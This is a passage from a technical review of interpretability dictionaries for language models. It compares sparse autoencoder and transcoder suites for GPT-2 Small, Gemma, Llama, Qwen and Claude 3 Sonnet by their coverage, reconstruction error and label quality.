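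The survey also helped explain why layer 5 has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, that seemed redundant. The features of 5.1 fired where at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier text, which suggested that this head needs a longer match. People had missed this possibility, and tests without any dictionary supported it. In random sequences that repeat, when only one token matched, 5.5 put about 70% of its attention on the token that had come next the first time. Head 5.1 put less than 30% there, but more than 70% once the match was longer. The researchers then took real text and shortened the longer matches to a single token. Attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 for head 5.1, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

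### How many heads do one thing

Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features. Another eight had one or two exceptions, four had two clear themes, and 118 had more. Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

They treat this figure as a lower bound. Ten related features are weak evidence that a head has a single role, because the eleventh might reveal another, whereas one unrelated feature seems to rule out a single role. But some errors would inflate the figure. A dictionary may contain spurious features, which would make a head with one role look as if it had two. Whether a head counts as polysemantic also depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of the text, and the annotator called it polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated. Someone else might reasonably have called it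 a context head. If the eight heads with minor exceptions also count as having one role, the polysemantic share falls to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues warn that the survey is "a rough heuristic" and probably does not capture any head's role completely. Ten features per head is a small sample, and ranking them by share can hide a secondary role behind a dominant one. The method also favours features that depend mostly on one head, so it misses work that several heads do together. The survey describes what a head writes, but not what determines which tokens the head attends to.

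### Neurons that recur in retrained models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) chose which MLP neurons to describe by looking for ones that recur across separately trained models, because these are more likely to represent something meaningful. They used five copies of GPT-2 Small that other researchers had trained from different random starting values, and five of the larger GPT-2 Medium.

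They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens, then compared each neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four. For GPT-2 Small that is more than five billion pairs. With so many candidates, the best match will show some correlation even if there is no true counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly rotating the activations of each layer in the other models, which roughly preserves the information in a layer but mixes its neurons together. The score is

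excess correlation = best match among neurons − best match after rotation

averaged over the four models. A neuron whose best matches average 0.75 before rotation and 0.20 after it scores 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5.

In GPT-2 Small, 4.16% of neurons (roughly 1,530) passed. In GPT-2 Medium, about 1.3% did (1,253 of 98,304). The researchers say no principled threshold exists, and the choice matters a lot. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to study the same five small models during training. At the last checkpoint they examined, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6.

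The recurring neurons were mostly easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many in GPT-2 Medium by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. Each test splits the tokens into two groups, and a neuron's score is the fraction of the variation in its activation that the split explains. Neurons in the most common family respond to one word or part of a word and are mainly in the first two layers. Others respond to the previous token, to a position in the text, or to grammatical categories such as plurals. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, the model has a neuron that responds most strongly to the letter on its own and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Topics were much harder to test for automatically, so the researchers expect they left many interpretable neurons unclassified.

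Some neurons were easier to understand from their effects than from what activates them. One makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. It fires most when the next token is a year, which suggests that it moderates predictions other neurons have already made. Another hardly changes which tokens the model predicts but makes its predictions less certain overall. A third controls an attention head in the next layer. When the neuron fires, the head attends more to the first token of the text, which provides almost nothing to copy, so the head contributes less. Separate lists of neurons and heads could both be accurate and still omit this connection.

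Nandan and colleagues report that setting all the recurring neurons to zero changed GPT-2 Small's predictions substantially, while setting the other 94% of its MLP neurons to zero changed them very little. This is a surprising claim from a short paper that used five million tokens of text, and it needs replication before anyone treats the recurring neurons as the ones that matter. The first layer also had a disproportionately large effect.

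More than nine in ten neurons have no close counterpart in another model with the same design and training data. Their descriptions cannot be transferred, which limits what this approach can add to a catalogue. Gurnee and colleagues take the lack of counterparts as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for describing most of what a network does.

### The indirect object circuit

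A catalogue is easier to check on a task if someone already knows how the model performs it. For GPT-2 Small, the best-known case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. On such sentences, it typically gives the right name about 27 times the probability of the wrong one (a log-probability difference of about 3.3).

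In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which works in three main steps:

1. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" appears twice and signal where it first appeared.
2. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

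Wang and colleagues had not worked out what the position signal in the first step consists of. Kissane and colleagues looked for it in their dictionary for layer 5. They removed one feature at a time and found three whose removal clearly weakened the preference for the right name. All three responded to a repeated word that had previously appeared next to "and". This suggested that the model registers whether the repeated name came before or after "and" rather than counting positions.

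They tested this without the dictionary. While the model processed one sentence, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from an altered sentence. When the altered sentence had all the names changed and filler text added in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, compared with setting the outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. With five other replacements, it retained between 29% and 68%.

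The dictionaries were much less useful for the rest of the circuit. Reconstructions of layers 1 to 6 roughly preserved the preference for the right name, but those of layers 0, 7 and 8 weakened it noticeably. Reconstructions of the last three layers strengthened it but distorted the model's predictions in other ways. Kissane and colleagues therefore could not use their features to trace the whole task. They suspect that the late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that such features are too rare for the autoencoder to learn easily.

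The failure at layer 0 is the most informative because its dictionary had the best scores. The dictionary recovered 99% of the layer's contribution on ordinary text, and 97% of its sampled features were interpretable.

### Learned features against known ones

The circuit also makes it possible to build a dictionary by hand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name and the order in which they first appear. They then computed one feature for each possible value. The feature for "the single name is Mary" is

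u_Mary = (average activation when the single name is Mary) − (average activation over all sentences)

The method approximates any activation by adding the overall average and the three features that apply to the sentence. Subtracting u_Mary and adding u_John changes the single name from Mary to John inside the model. The method involves no learning beyond taking averages, but it requires knowing which attributes matter.

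This supervised dictionary served as the standard for judging learned ones in three tests. The first replaces the activations in part of the circuit with a dictionary's reconstructions and measures how much of the preference for the right name remains. The second removes the reconstructions and leaves only the average and the reconstruction error. If the model still prefers the right name, the dictionary has missed information that the task uses. The third edits one attribute and checks whether the model then predicts the same token as it does with activations from a sentence that really has the new value.

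Ordinary sparse autoencoders passed the first two tests when trained only on sentences of this type, but not when trained on general web text. At editing, they did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary even when trained on the task's own sentences. Two newer designs, gated and top-k autoencoders, came close to the supervised dictionary. Top-k autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active, which Makelov and colleagues set to three, as in that dictionary.

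Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit meant to change one name can succeed by replacing the whole description of the sentence. For example, a dictionary might have a separate feature for every combination of two names and an order, which would take about 100,000 features. It could then represent each sentence perfectly with one feature, and swapping that feature for another would produce any edit the researchers wanted.

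The newer designs did best when the researchers could pick whichever features brought the activation closest to its target, and less well when they had to choose features by how well those features matched a description, such as "the single name is Mary". People using a catalogue have to choose by description, because they search the labels. The public dictionaries for GPT-2 Small were trained on general text, so the good results for autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences don't apply to them.

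The supervised dictionary has a limitation too, because the first name in these sentences is always the one before "and". A feature labelled "first name" would pass every test even if the model relies on "and", as Kissane and colleagues found it does. The two labels can be distinguished only by changing the sentence pattern.

### Putting the inventories together

Adding up the separate catalogues doesn't give a count of distinct features. The residual stream accumulates the layers' outputs, so one property may appear in an attention dictionary and again in several residual stream dictionaries, and the 640,000 features include an unknown number of repeats. The recurring neurons belong to retrained copies of GPT-2 Small, whereas Kissane and colleagues surveyed OpenAI's original. Neurons with the same layer and number in different copies have no particular relation to each other.

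The catalogues also describe some of the same heads differently. In layers 0 to 10, eleven heads appear both in the indirect object circuit and in the list of notable heads from the 144-head survey. The two descriptions agree for five of them and differ for six. Some examples:

| Head | Theme of its top features | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Repeated tokens | Detects repeated tokens |
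| 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 9.9 | Copying, usually of names | Copies the right name |
| 0.1 | The word "of" | Detects repeated tokens |
| 7.9 | Phrases of reasoning and justification | Steers attention away from the repeated name |
| 10.10 | Completing capital letters | Backup for copying the name |

Both descriptions of a polysemantic head can be correct. Sentences about Mary and John are rare in ordinary text, so the head's part in them might rank well below its ten main features. Backup heads are even harder to spot, because they mostly take over when researchers disable the main name movers. But head 10.10 was one of only 14 candidates for having a single role, because all ten of its features shared a theme. Its place in the circuit suggests that it has another role and that even this short list is too long.

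In one case, Kissane and colleagues joined two catalogues, combining their layer 5 dictionary with one of Bloom's for the residual stream to explain what determines where name mover head 9.9 attends. The head computes an attention score by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. They wrote both vectors as sums of features, so the score became a sum over pairs of features. Across 100 sentences, eight pairs accounted for 62% of the variation in the part of the score they studied, and terms involving reconstruction error accounted for about 15%.

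The calculation also corrected the earlier account of the circuit. The features reduce attention to the name after "and" when that name is the repeated one, as Wang and colleagues had described, but when the repeated name comes first, they increase attention to the other name. The calculation covers only one route between three heads, on one type of sentence.

Following such routes through the whole model also requires tracing them through the MLP layers. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that traces features from one attention layer to another, but it stops at an MLP layer, where the non-linear function prevents them from splitting the output into separate contributions. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to continue the trace through MLP layers. A transcoder feature's influence on a later feature is its current activation multiplied by a connection strength that depends only on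 the weights. They applied this method to another known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes a range of years with a number larger than the starting year. Each method has explained parts of selected tasks, but there is still no single list of features and connections across the 12 layers that accounts for the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

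## Gemma, Llama and Qwen: dictionaries for every layer

GPT-2 Small's catalogues came from several makers who used different methods. For some newer models, a single team has used one method to train dictionaries for every layer and released them as a suite. The largest suite described here is Google's Gemma Scope 2. It covers Gemma 3, a family of open language models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

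### Gemma Scope 2

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders at three sites in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream after both. They also trained a transcoder for every MLP layer. Each of these comes in a narrow version with about 16,000 features and a wide one with about 262,000. At four depths in each model, they trained additional widths, with up to about a million features for the residual stream.

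The autoencoders use a function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, leaves activations above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training penalises the number of active features directly, using an approximation because this count has no useful gradient. The penalty grows with the square of the difference between the count and a target, so the team could train dictionaries with about 10, 50, 100 or 150 active features per token. An extra penalty on features that fire very often let the team eliminate all those that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

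Every dictionary also has a counterpart for the chat version of its model. To make these, McDougall and colleagues took users' messages from two public collections, had the Gemma chat models answer them, and continued training the existing dictionaries on the resulting activations.

The suite includes crosscoders to capture features that span several layers. Each crosscoder describes four layers with a single set of features. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, which imitate all the MLP layers together. Both types take a lot of compute to train because a feature needs a separate direction for every layer it can write to.

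McDougall and colleagues don't report how much computation their training used. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in the original *Gemma Scope* that they used more than a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 22 million gigabytes. Storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than computing them again.

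### The other suites

Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, plus three layers of the 27B version. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper describes its suite as 256 autoencoders, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions per layer and two widths. One position has transcoders, so strictly the suite consists of 192 autoencoders and 64 transcoders.

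*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for seven of the team's own models, including two in which each token passes through only some of the MLP components. It covers every layer, but only the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also covers the attention and MLP outputs, for the chat versions of Qwen3. Its dictionaries were trained on public text, but Google and the Qwen Team used their own private data, so their training is hard for outsiders to repeat.

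The table counts the dictionaries that exist at every layer, with one sparsity level for each width:

| Suite | Models | Sites per layer | Dictionaries | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 3 | 408 | 25.0 million |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4, including transcoders | 256 | 21.0 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Five sizes of Gemma 3 | 3 | about 1,130 | about 157 million |
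| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen models | 1 | 360 | 25.8 million |

The Gemma Scope 2 figures assume 188 layers across the five models. They leave out the transcoders and the chat versions.

### What 30 million features means

Lieberum and colleagues put the size of Gemma Scope at more than 30 million features, and note that many of these probably overlap. The total is easy to reconstruct from the widths they list:

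| Part of the suite | Calculation | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, every layer | 26 layers × 3 sites × (16,384 + 65,536) | 6.4 million |
| Gemma 2 9B, every layer | 42 layers × 3 sites × (16,384 + 131,072) | 18.6 million |
| Both models, extra widths at selected layers | | 8.1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B and the 9B chat model, three layers each | | 0.8 million |
| Total | | 33.9 million |

Google also released the dictionaries at several sparsity levels, which brings the total to more than 2,000 autoencoders. If these extra versions have similar widths, the suite has well over 100 million entries.

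Many of the entries describe the same activations. The residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has seven dictionaries, with widths from 16,384 to about a million. Together they have 2.1 million entries for one vector of 2,304 numbers. Some entries in the wider dictionaries are new, and others result from feature splitting. In Llama Scope, for example, the wide dictionary for one layer has a feature for Brexit, and the closest feature in the narrow one responds to historical movements in general. A total across both dictionaries counts both features.

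Features also recur from layer to layer. McDougall and colleagues built their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, but simply joining these produced features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They got better coverage by starting with the earliest layer and, for each feature they chose, excluding the most similar ones in later layers.

Covering each place in Gemma 2 9B with one dictionary, at the largest width available at every place, would take 126 dictionaries with 16.5 million entries in total, including repeats between layers. Gemma Scope 2 adds more repetition because each dictionary for a chat model started as a copy of the one for the base model. The number of distinct features in any of these suites is unknown and could be far below the advertised total.

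### How much of the model survives

Google's team and He et al. both report how much the loss increases when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the model's original activations. They don't convert this increase to a percentage of behaviour recovered, which would require choosing a baseline.

In both Gemma suites, the increase is largest for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because the output of one attention or MLP layer is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it makes little difference to what later layers receive. Suppose a layer's output has length 1 and the residual stream has length 10. If a dictionary misses 20% of the squared length of each, the error has length √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for the layer's output and 4.5 for the stream.

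He and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 3.1 8B. Their residual stream dictionaries generally did better than the others, including by increasing the loss less. The researchers suspect that some features build up over several layers, so any one layer's output contains only a fragment of each, which acts as noise in training. The two suites differ in the model, the text and the design of the autoencoder, and any of these could explain the conflict. Measuring behaviour recovered would not resolve it, because that measure's baseline favours the residual stream.

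The wide dictionary for the residual stream in the middle of Llama raised the loss by 0.162. With a loss in natural logarithms, this means the model gives the correct next token about 15% less probability on (geometric) average. The same dictionary raised the loss by only 0.090 on chats with the chat version of Llama. He and colleagues caution that chat text may be less sensitive to errors, so the dictionary isn't necessarily a better description of the chat model.

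Google ran a similar comparison on Gemma 2 9B. Dictionaries trained on the base model raised the chat model's loss almost as little as those trained on the chat model, but they left more of its activations unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a catalogue of the base model's features could look nearly complete for the chat model when judged by loss, while missing much of what makes the chat model different.

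Gemma Scope's dictionaries also varied in performance with the kind of text, doing best on a set of formulaic maths problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the Europarl result to training text that was mostly English. An average over English web pages is therefore poor evidence of how well the catalogue covers other languages.

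In the first suite, transcoders on Gemma 2 2B raised the loss more than MLP-output autoencoders did with the same number of active features. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible causes, including differences between the models and an error in one of the implementations. For Gemma Scope 2, Google also trained transcoders with an extra matrix that connects the input directly to the output. This matrix handles the linear part of the layer's computation, and adding it improved the reconstruction.

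### Large activations and flattering scores

Researchers also report how much of the variation in the activations a dictionary fails to reproduce. This figure can be misleading, as Delisle and Tan show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In many language models, a few activations, often at the first token, are so large that most of the variation lies along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variation, then

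unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest)

Autoencoders rebuild the main direction almost perfectly, since errors there would add a lot to the training loss. If that direction accounts for 90% of the variance and the dictionary misses 30% of the rest, the reported error is only 3%.

Delisle and Tan calculated both figures for residual stream dictionaries from several suites, using text from Wikipedia. Each cell in the table gives the unexplained share of all the variation, followed by the unexplained share outside the main direction:

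| Model and dictionary size | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 15%, 16% | 18%, 22% | 21%, 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 | 17%, 18% | 18%, 27% | 22%, 23% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 65,536 | 5%, 11% | 11%, 25% | 17%, 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 33%, 34% | 32%, 32% | 36%, 38% |

In the Gemma models, the dictionaries are best in the early layer and, outside the main direction, worst in the middle one. On the usual measure, the newer suite leaves 11% unexplained in the middle layer of Gemma 3 1B, against 18% for the older suite in Gemma 2 2B. Outside the main direction, the newer suite does slightly worse, at 25% against 22%. The models and the numbers of active features differ, so these figures don't show whether Google's training got better or worse.

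Llama Scope's dictionaries have the highest errors in the table, partly because they use about 32–35 active features per token, while the Gemma dictionaries use 49–74. A dictionary of the same size for the middle of Gemma 2 2B leaves 26% unexplained outside the main direction when it uses 38 active features. He and colleagues' figures for Llama are also hard to compare with Google's, because Google measures error relative to an activation's distance from the average. He and colleagues measure it relative to the activation's full squared length, so reproducing the average counts towards a dictionary's score.

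The Qwen Team removed large activations, which occur most often at the first token of a text, from Qwen-Scope's training data to keep training stable. When Delisle and Tan included tokens with these activations at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the unexplained share was 102%, meaning the dictionary did worse than always guessing the average. Without them, it was 24%. Only about 0.8% of the tokens were affected, but the dictionary gives no usable description of them.

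### Labels and tests of labels

Labelling features is now cheap. EleutherAI estimated that it costs less than a tenth of a cent per feature for GPT-2. At that rate, labelling the 25 million entries in Gemma Scope's every-layer dictionaries would cost about $22,000, and labelling the 157 million in Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $136,000. A more capable labelling model or longer examples would raise the price, but a company that can train the dictionaries could still afford it.

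The suites' makers have tested labels only on samples. McDougall and colleagues show a language model passages in which a feature fires and passages in which it doesn't, and ask it to explain the feature. They then give a model this explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and ask it to pick out the ones in which the feature fires.

This test needs one yes-or-no answer per passage, whereas OpenAI's original method needed a number for every token. It is also easier to pass. Suppose a feature fires only on the word "oven" in recipes. The label "recipes" could get a perfect score, because the test doesn't measure which word made the feature fire.

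In Gemma 3 1B, features that fire often scored slightly lower than rare ones. Wider dictionaries and more active features improved reconstruction but had little effect on the scores. This is encouraging for building a bigger catalogue, since the added features seem about as easy to describe as the others.

Such scores depend on which model writes the labels and which one checks them. Delisle and Tan labelled the 100 most important features in one of their dictionaries for Pythia-1.4B. When a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them, the average was 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models swapped roles, the average for the same features was 0.67.

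For the original Gemma Scope, Google relied on an earlier study in which people rated features and a language model predicted the features' activations from written explanations. The study compared JumpReLU with two other autoencoder designs and found little difference among the three. It covered nine of the 126 places in Gemma 2 9B that have dictionaries, all in layers 9, 20 and 31.

Llama Scope used GPT-4o to describe and grade 768 features. Half came from ordinary autoencoders trained for comparison. The other 384 came from the kind of dictionary in the Llama Scope release, or about one for every 55,000 entries in that release. All of these came from the residual stream, at three layers. GPT-4o saw the 20 passages that activated a feature most and graded their consistency from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for a clear pattern without exceptions.

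About 10% of the features got the lowest grade, and a manual check of some of them gave the same result. Calling the other 90% explained would be an overstatement, because a grade of 2 means only a broad theme with little structure, and no model had to predict anything from the descriptions. The grades also don't cover weaker activations, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the features do

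All of these tests ask when a feature fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked at the weights instead, which requires no example texts and no labelling model. For each feature in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they calculated two lists of scores, with one score for every token in the vocabulary:

input scores = e · W_Eᵀ

output scores = norm(d) · W_U

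Here e is the direction the feature's encoder detects, and d is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. The matrix W_E turns tokens into vectors at the start of the model, and W_U turns the final vector into token scores. The function norm is the rescaling the model applies before W_U. Tokens with high input scores tend to switch the feature on, and the feature makes tokens with high output scores more likely.

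Liu and Deng then looked for features whose ten highest-scoring tokens belong together. These tokens had to have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and the feature's 100 highest scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "chilled" and similar words. Another promotes "your" in several languages.

Using the output scores, Liu and Deng found that an average of 24% of the features in a layer passed all three tests for Gemma 2 2B, and 26% for Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on their thresholds, each of which they chose so that half the features in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model would pass. An eighth of that layer's features would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and half would if the tests always agreed.

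The spelling test also excludes some features that most people would find meaningful. A feature that promotes "dog", "puppy" and "kennel" might fail it, while one that promotes "ex", "EX" and "exh" passed. So the results don't mean that three-quarters of the features are meaningless.

The pattern across layers is more reliable, because it barely changed when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds. In the Gemma models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer. With the input scores, Llama's share is instead very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third.

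The difference comes from how the models represent tokens. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens, so a feature that recognises a word also appears to promote it. Llama uses separate matrices, which makes it possible to see that its early features mostly recognise input tokens and its late ones mostly predict output tokens. A catalogue that describes every feature by the tokens it promotes would therefore contain almost no useful information about Llama's early layers.

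To check whether the weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng removed features while the model was running. In each layer, they tested 100 features that had passed, each on the text that activated it most, and measured how much removing it changed the score of the token it most promotes. For comparison, they removed another feature of matching size that was active at the same position but had not passed. Removing the feature that had passed changed the score more in 88–100% of the pairs in each set. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features that had passed, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

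The researchers chose the token from the feature's own direction, so some effect was expected. Later layers could have cancelled that effect but rarely did. This makes the experiment a better test of function than any of the label scores, though only for features whose function is to promote particular tokens.

Other features may act mainly through attention. A feature's direction also feeds into the next attention layer, where it can change which earlier tokens a token attends to or how strongly later tokens attend to it. Liu and Deng found that features are most involved in attention in the middle layers, where in Gemma the fewest features promote a coherent set of tokens. Neither the texts that activate such a feature nor the words it promotes would show its effect on attention.

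### Using a suite without a full list of labels

Many uses of these suites don't need a description of every feature. The Qwen Team, for example, starts from a behaviour and searches for the features behind it. In one case, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt with some Chinese mixed in. The researchers ranked features by their activity on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese near the top. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. They also strengthened a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style.

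Researchers also find features by comparing texts with and without a property, such as toxicity, and picking the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups. This method works even if the dictionary has no labels, but it can't show that the chosen features are the only ones involved.

Google's team has moved in a similar direction. McDougall and colleagues write that their views on sparse autoencoders changed in the year before they released Gemma Scope 2. They are now "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and more interested in tracing large circuits and in practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. They released the suite because of a surge in work using dictionaries for such purposes, and because the research that followed their first suite had encouraged them. Comprehensive suites also remain too expensive for most outside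 researchers to train.

In their 2024 list of open problems, Lieberum and colleagues noted that dictionaries miss some features that wider ones capture, and asked how to measure how much is missing and how much that matters. McDougall and colleagues still list this question as unsolved. They also call for comparisons between dictionaries and simpler methods on practical tasks.

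## Claude 3 Sonnet: testing a dictionary against lists of known concepts

Google's researchers could not say how many features their dictionaries were missing. A dictionary's labels don't help, since they describe only the features it has. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had approached the problem by taking lists of things Claude 3 Sonnet had learned about, such as the boroughs of London, and checking how many had a feature of their own.

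### Three dictionaries for one layer

Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, and the paper does not give its size. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several of those layers produce together may appear as one direction.

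| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live entries.

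The team checked samples of the dictionary rather than reading every entry. They inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, describe 100 of each and predict their activations. Features did better than neurons in both comparisons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most entries were not copies of neurons.

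The researchers studied a few features much more closely. One fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and other programming mistakes. When the researchers forced the feature on while Sonnet processed correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it far below zero on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. This is good evidence for the label "code error", but it doesn't show that the feature covers every kind of error. The team suspects that many other features represent other kinds.

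### Starting from the concept

The coverage test has three steps:

1. Give Sonnet a phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which features are active on the last token.
2. Take the five most active features and have Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. Have a person read the five explanations and judge whether any of them singles out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

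On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the largest dictionary responds to that bridge. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A person judging whether the dictionary has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would easily accept the first. If it were missing, they would have to decide whether the feature for phrases involving "Golden Gate" was close enough.

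Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary had features for about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32. Coverage rose with the size of the dictionary, and the researchers concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found.

### The frequency rule

The concepts without features were mostly rare ones. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely or never did not. To measure the relationship, Templeton and colleagues tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They favoured single-word names with few other meanings.

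*Scaling Monosemanticity* estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. The count is rough because it includes the verb "lead" along with the metal and misses any name followed by a comma or full stop.

In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below

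1 / (number of live features)

The threshold was similar in all four categories. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, it was slightly less than one mention in 12 million tokens.

Multiplying a concept's frequency by the number of live features gives a single number that can be compared across dictionaries. A concept with a product of 1 or more probably has a feature, and one with a product far below 1 probably doesn't:

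| Dictionary | Once in 500,000 tokens | Once in 2.5 million | Once in 10 million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 4 million | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 34 million | 23 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.012 |

When the researchers plotted coverage against this product instead of the raw frequency, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. The researchers suggest that this may be related to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the first. If a dictionary's N live features represent the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts will be about 1/N as frequent as the most common one.

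By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Such a concept would still appear 10,000 times in ten trillion tokens of text, often enough for a large model to learn a good deal about it.

The extrapolation is long, though, because a billion live features is more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary has, and the three dictionaries behind the rule differ by a factor of only 11. The count of live features also depends on the sample of 10 million tokens used to identify dead ones. If a feature fires on just one concept, which appears once in 12 million tokens, the chance that it never fires in the sample is e^(−10/12), or about 43%, and it would then count as dead even though it works. Real features usually fire on related text too, which lowers the chance, but some of the largest dictionary's 22 million "dead"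 entries may be features for rare things.

### Rare for the model or rare for the autoencoder

The autoencoders' training text was very similar to Sonnet's. A rare concept might therefore lack a feature because it appeared too few times in the autoencoder's training text, or because Sonnet had not learned a distinct direction for it. Templeton and colleagues could not distinguish between these two explanations.

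In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) changed the text used to train the autoencoder and kept the model the same. They started with an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. They used a small sample of physics writing to search a large collection of web text for similar passages, then trained the dictionary further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they trained another copy of the dictionary on the whole collection.

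They then sorted the tokens in a set of physics papers by frequency and checked how many were among the ten tokens that some feature promotes most. The dictionary with extra physics training included considerably more of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so the difference must come from the text used to train them. At least some features are therefore missing from a general dictionary because of the autoencoder. The measure is loose, because a feature can promote a token without representing it.

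Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that the examples the autoencoder reconstructs worst count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Theirs minimises

(1/t) log( average of e^(t × loss) )

where a larger t gives more weight to the worst cases. If one example has a loss of 1 and another a loss of 3, the ordinary average is 2. With t = 10, the formula gives 2.93, so the autoencoder gains almost nothing by improving the easy example. The researchers found that this captured more rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones.

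Specialised training takes much less compute than training a dictionary with a billion entries, but someone has to choose the subject first. The physics dictionary is no larger than the one it started from, so its new features may well have replaced features for other subjects. Cataloguing a whole model this way would require a great many specialised dictionaries and a complete list of subjects, which nobody has.

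### How the test can go wrong

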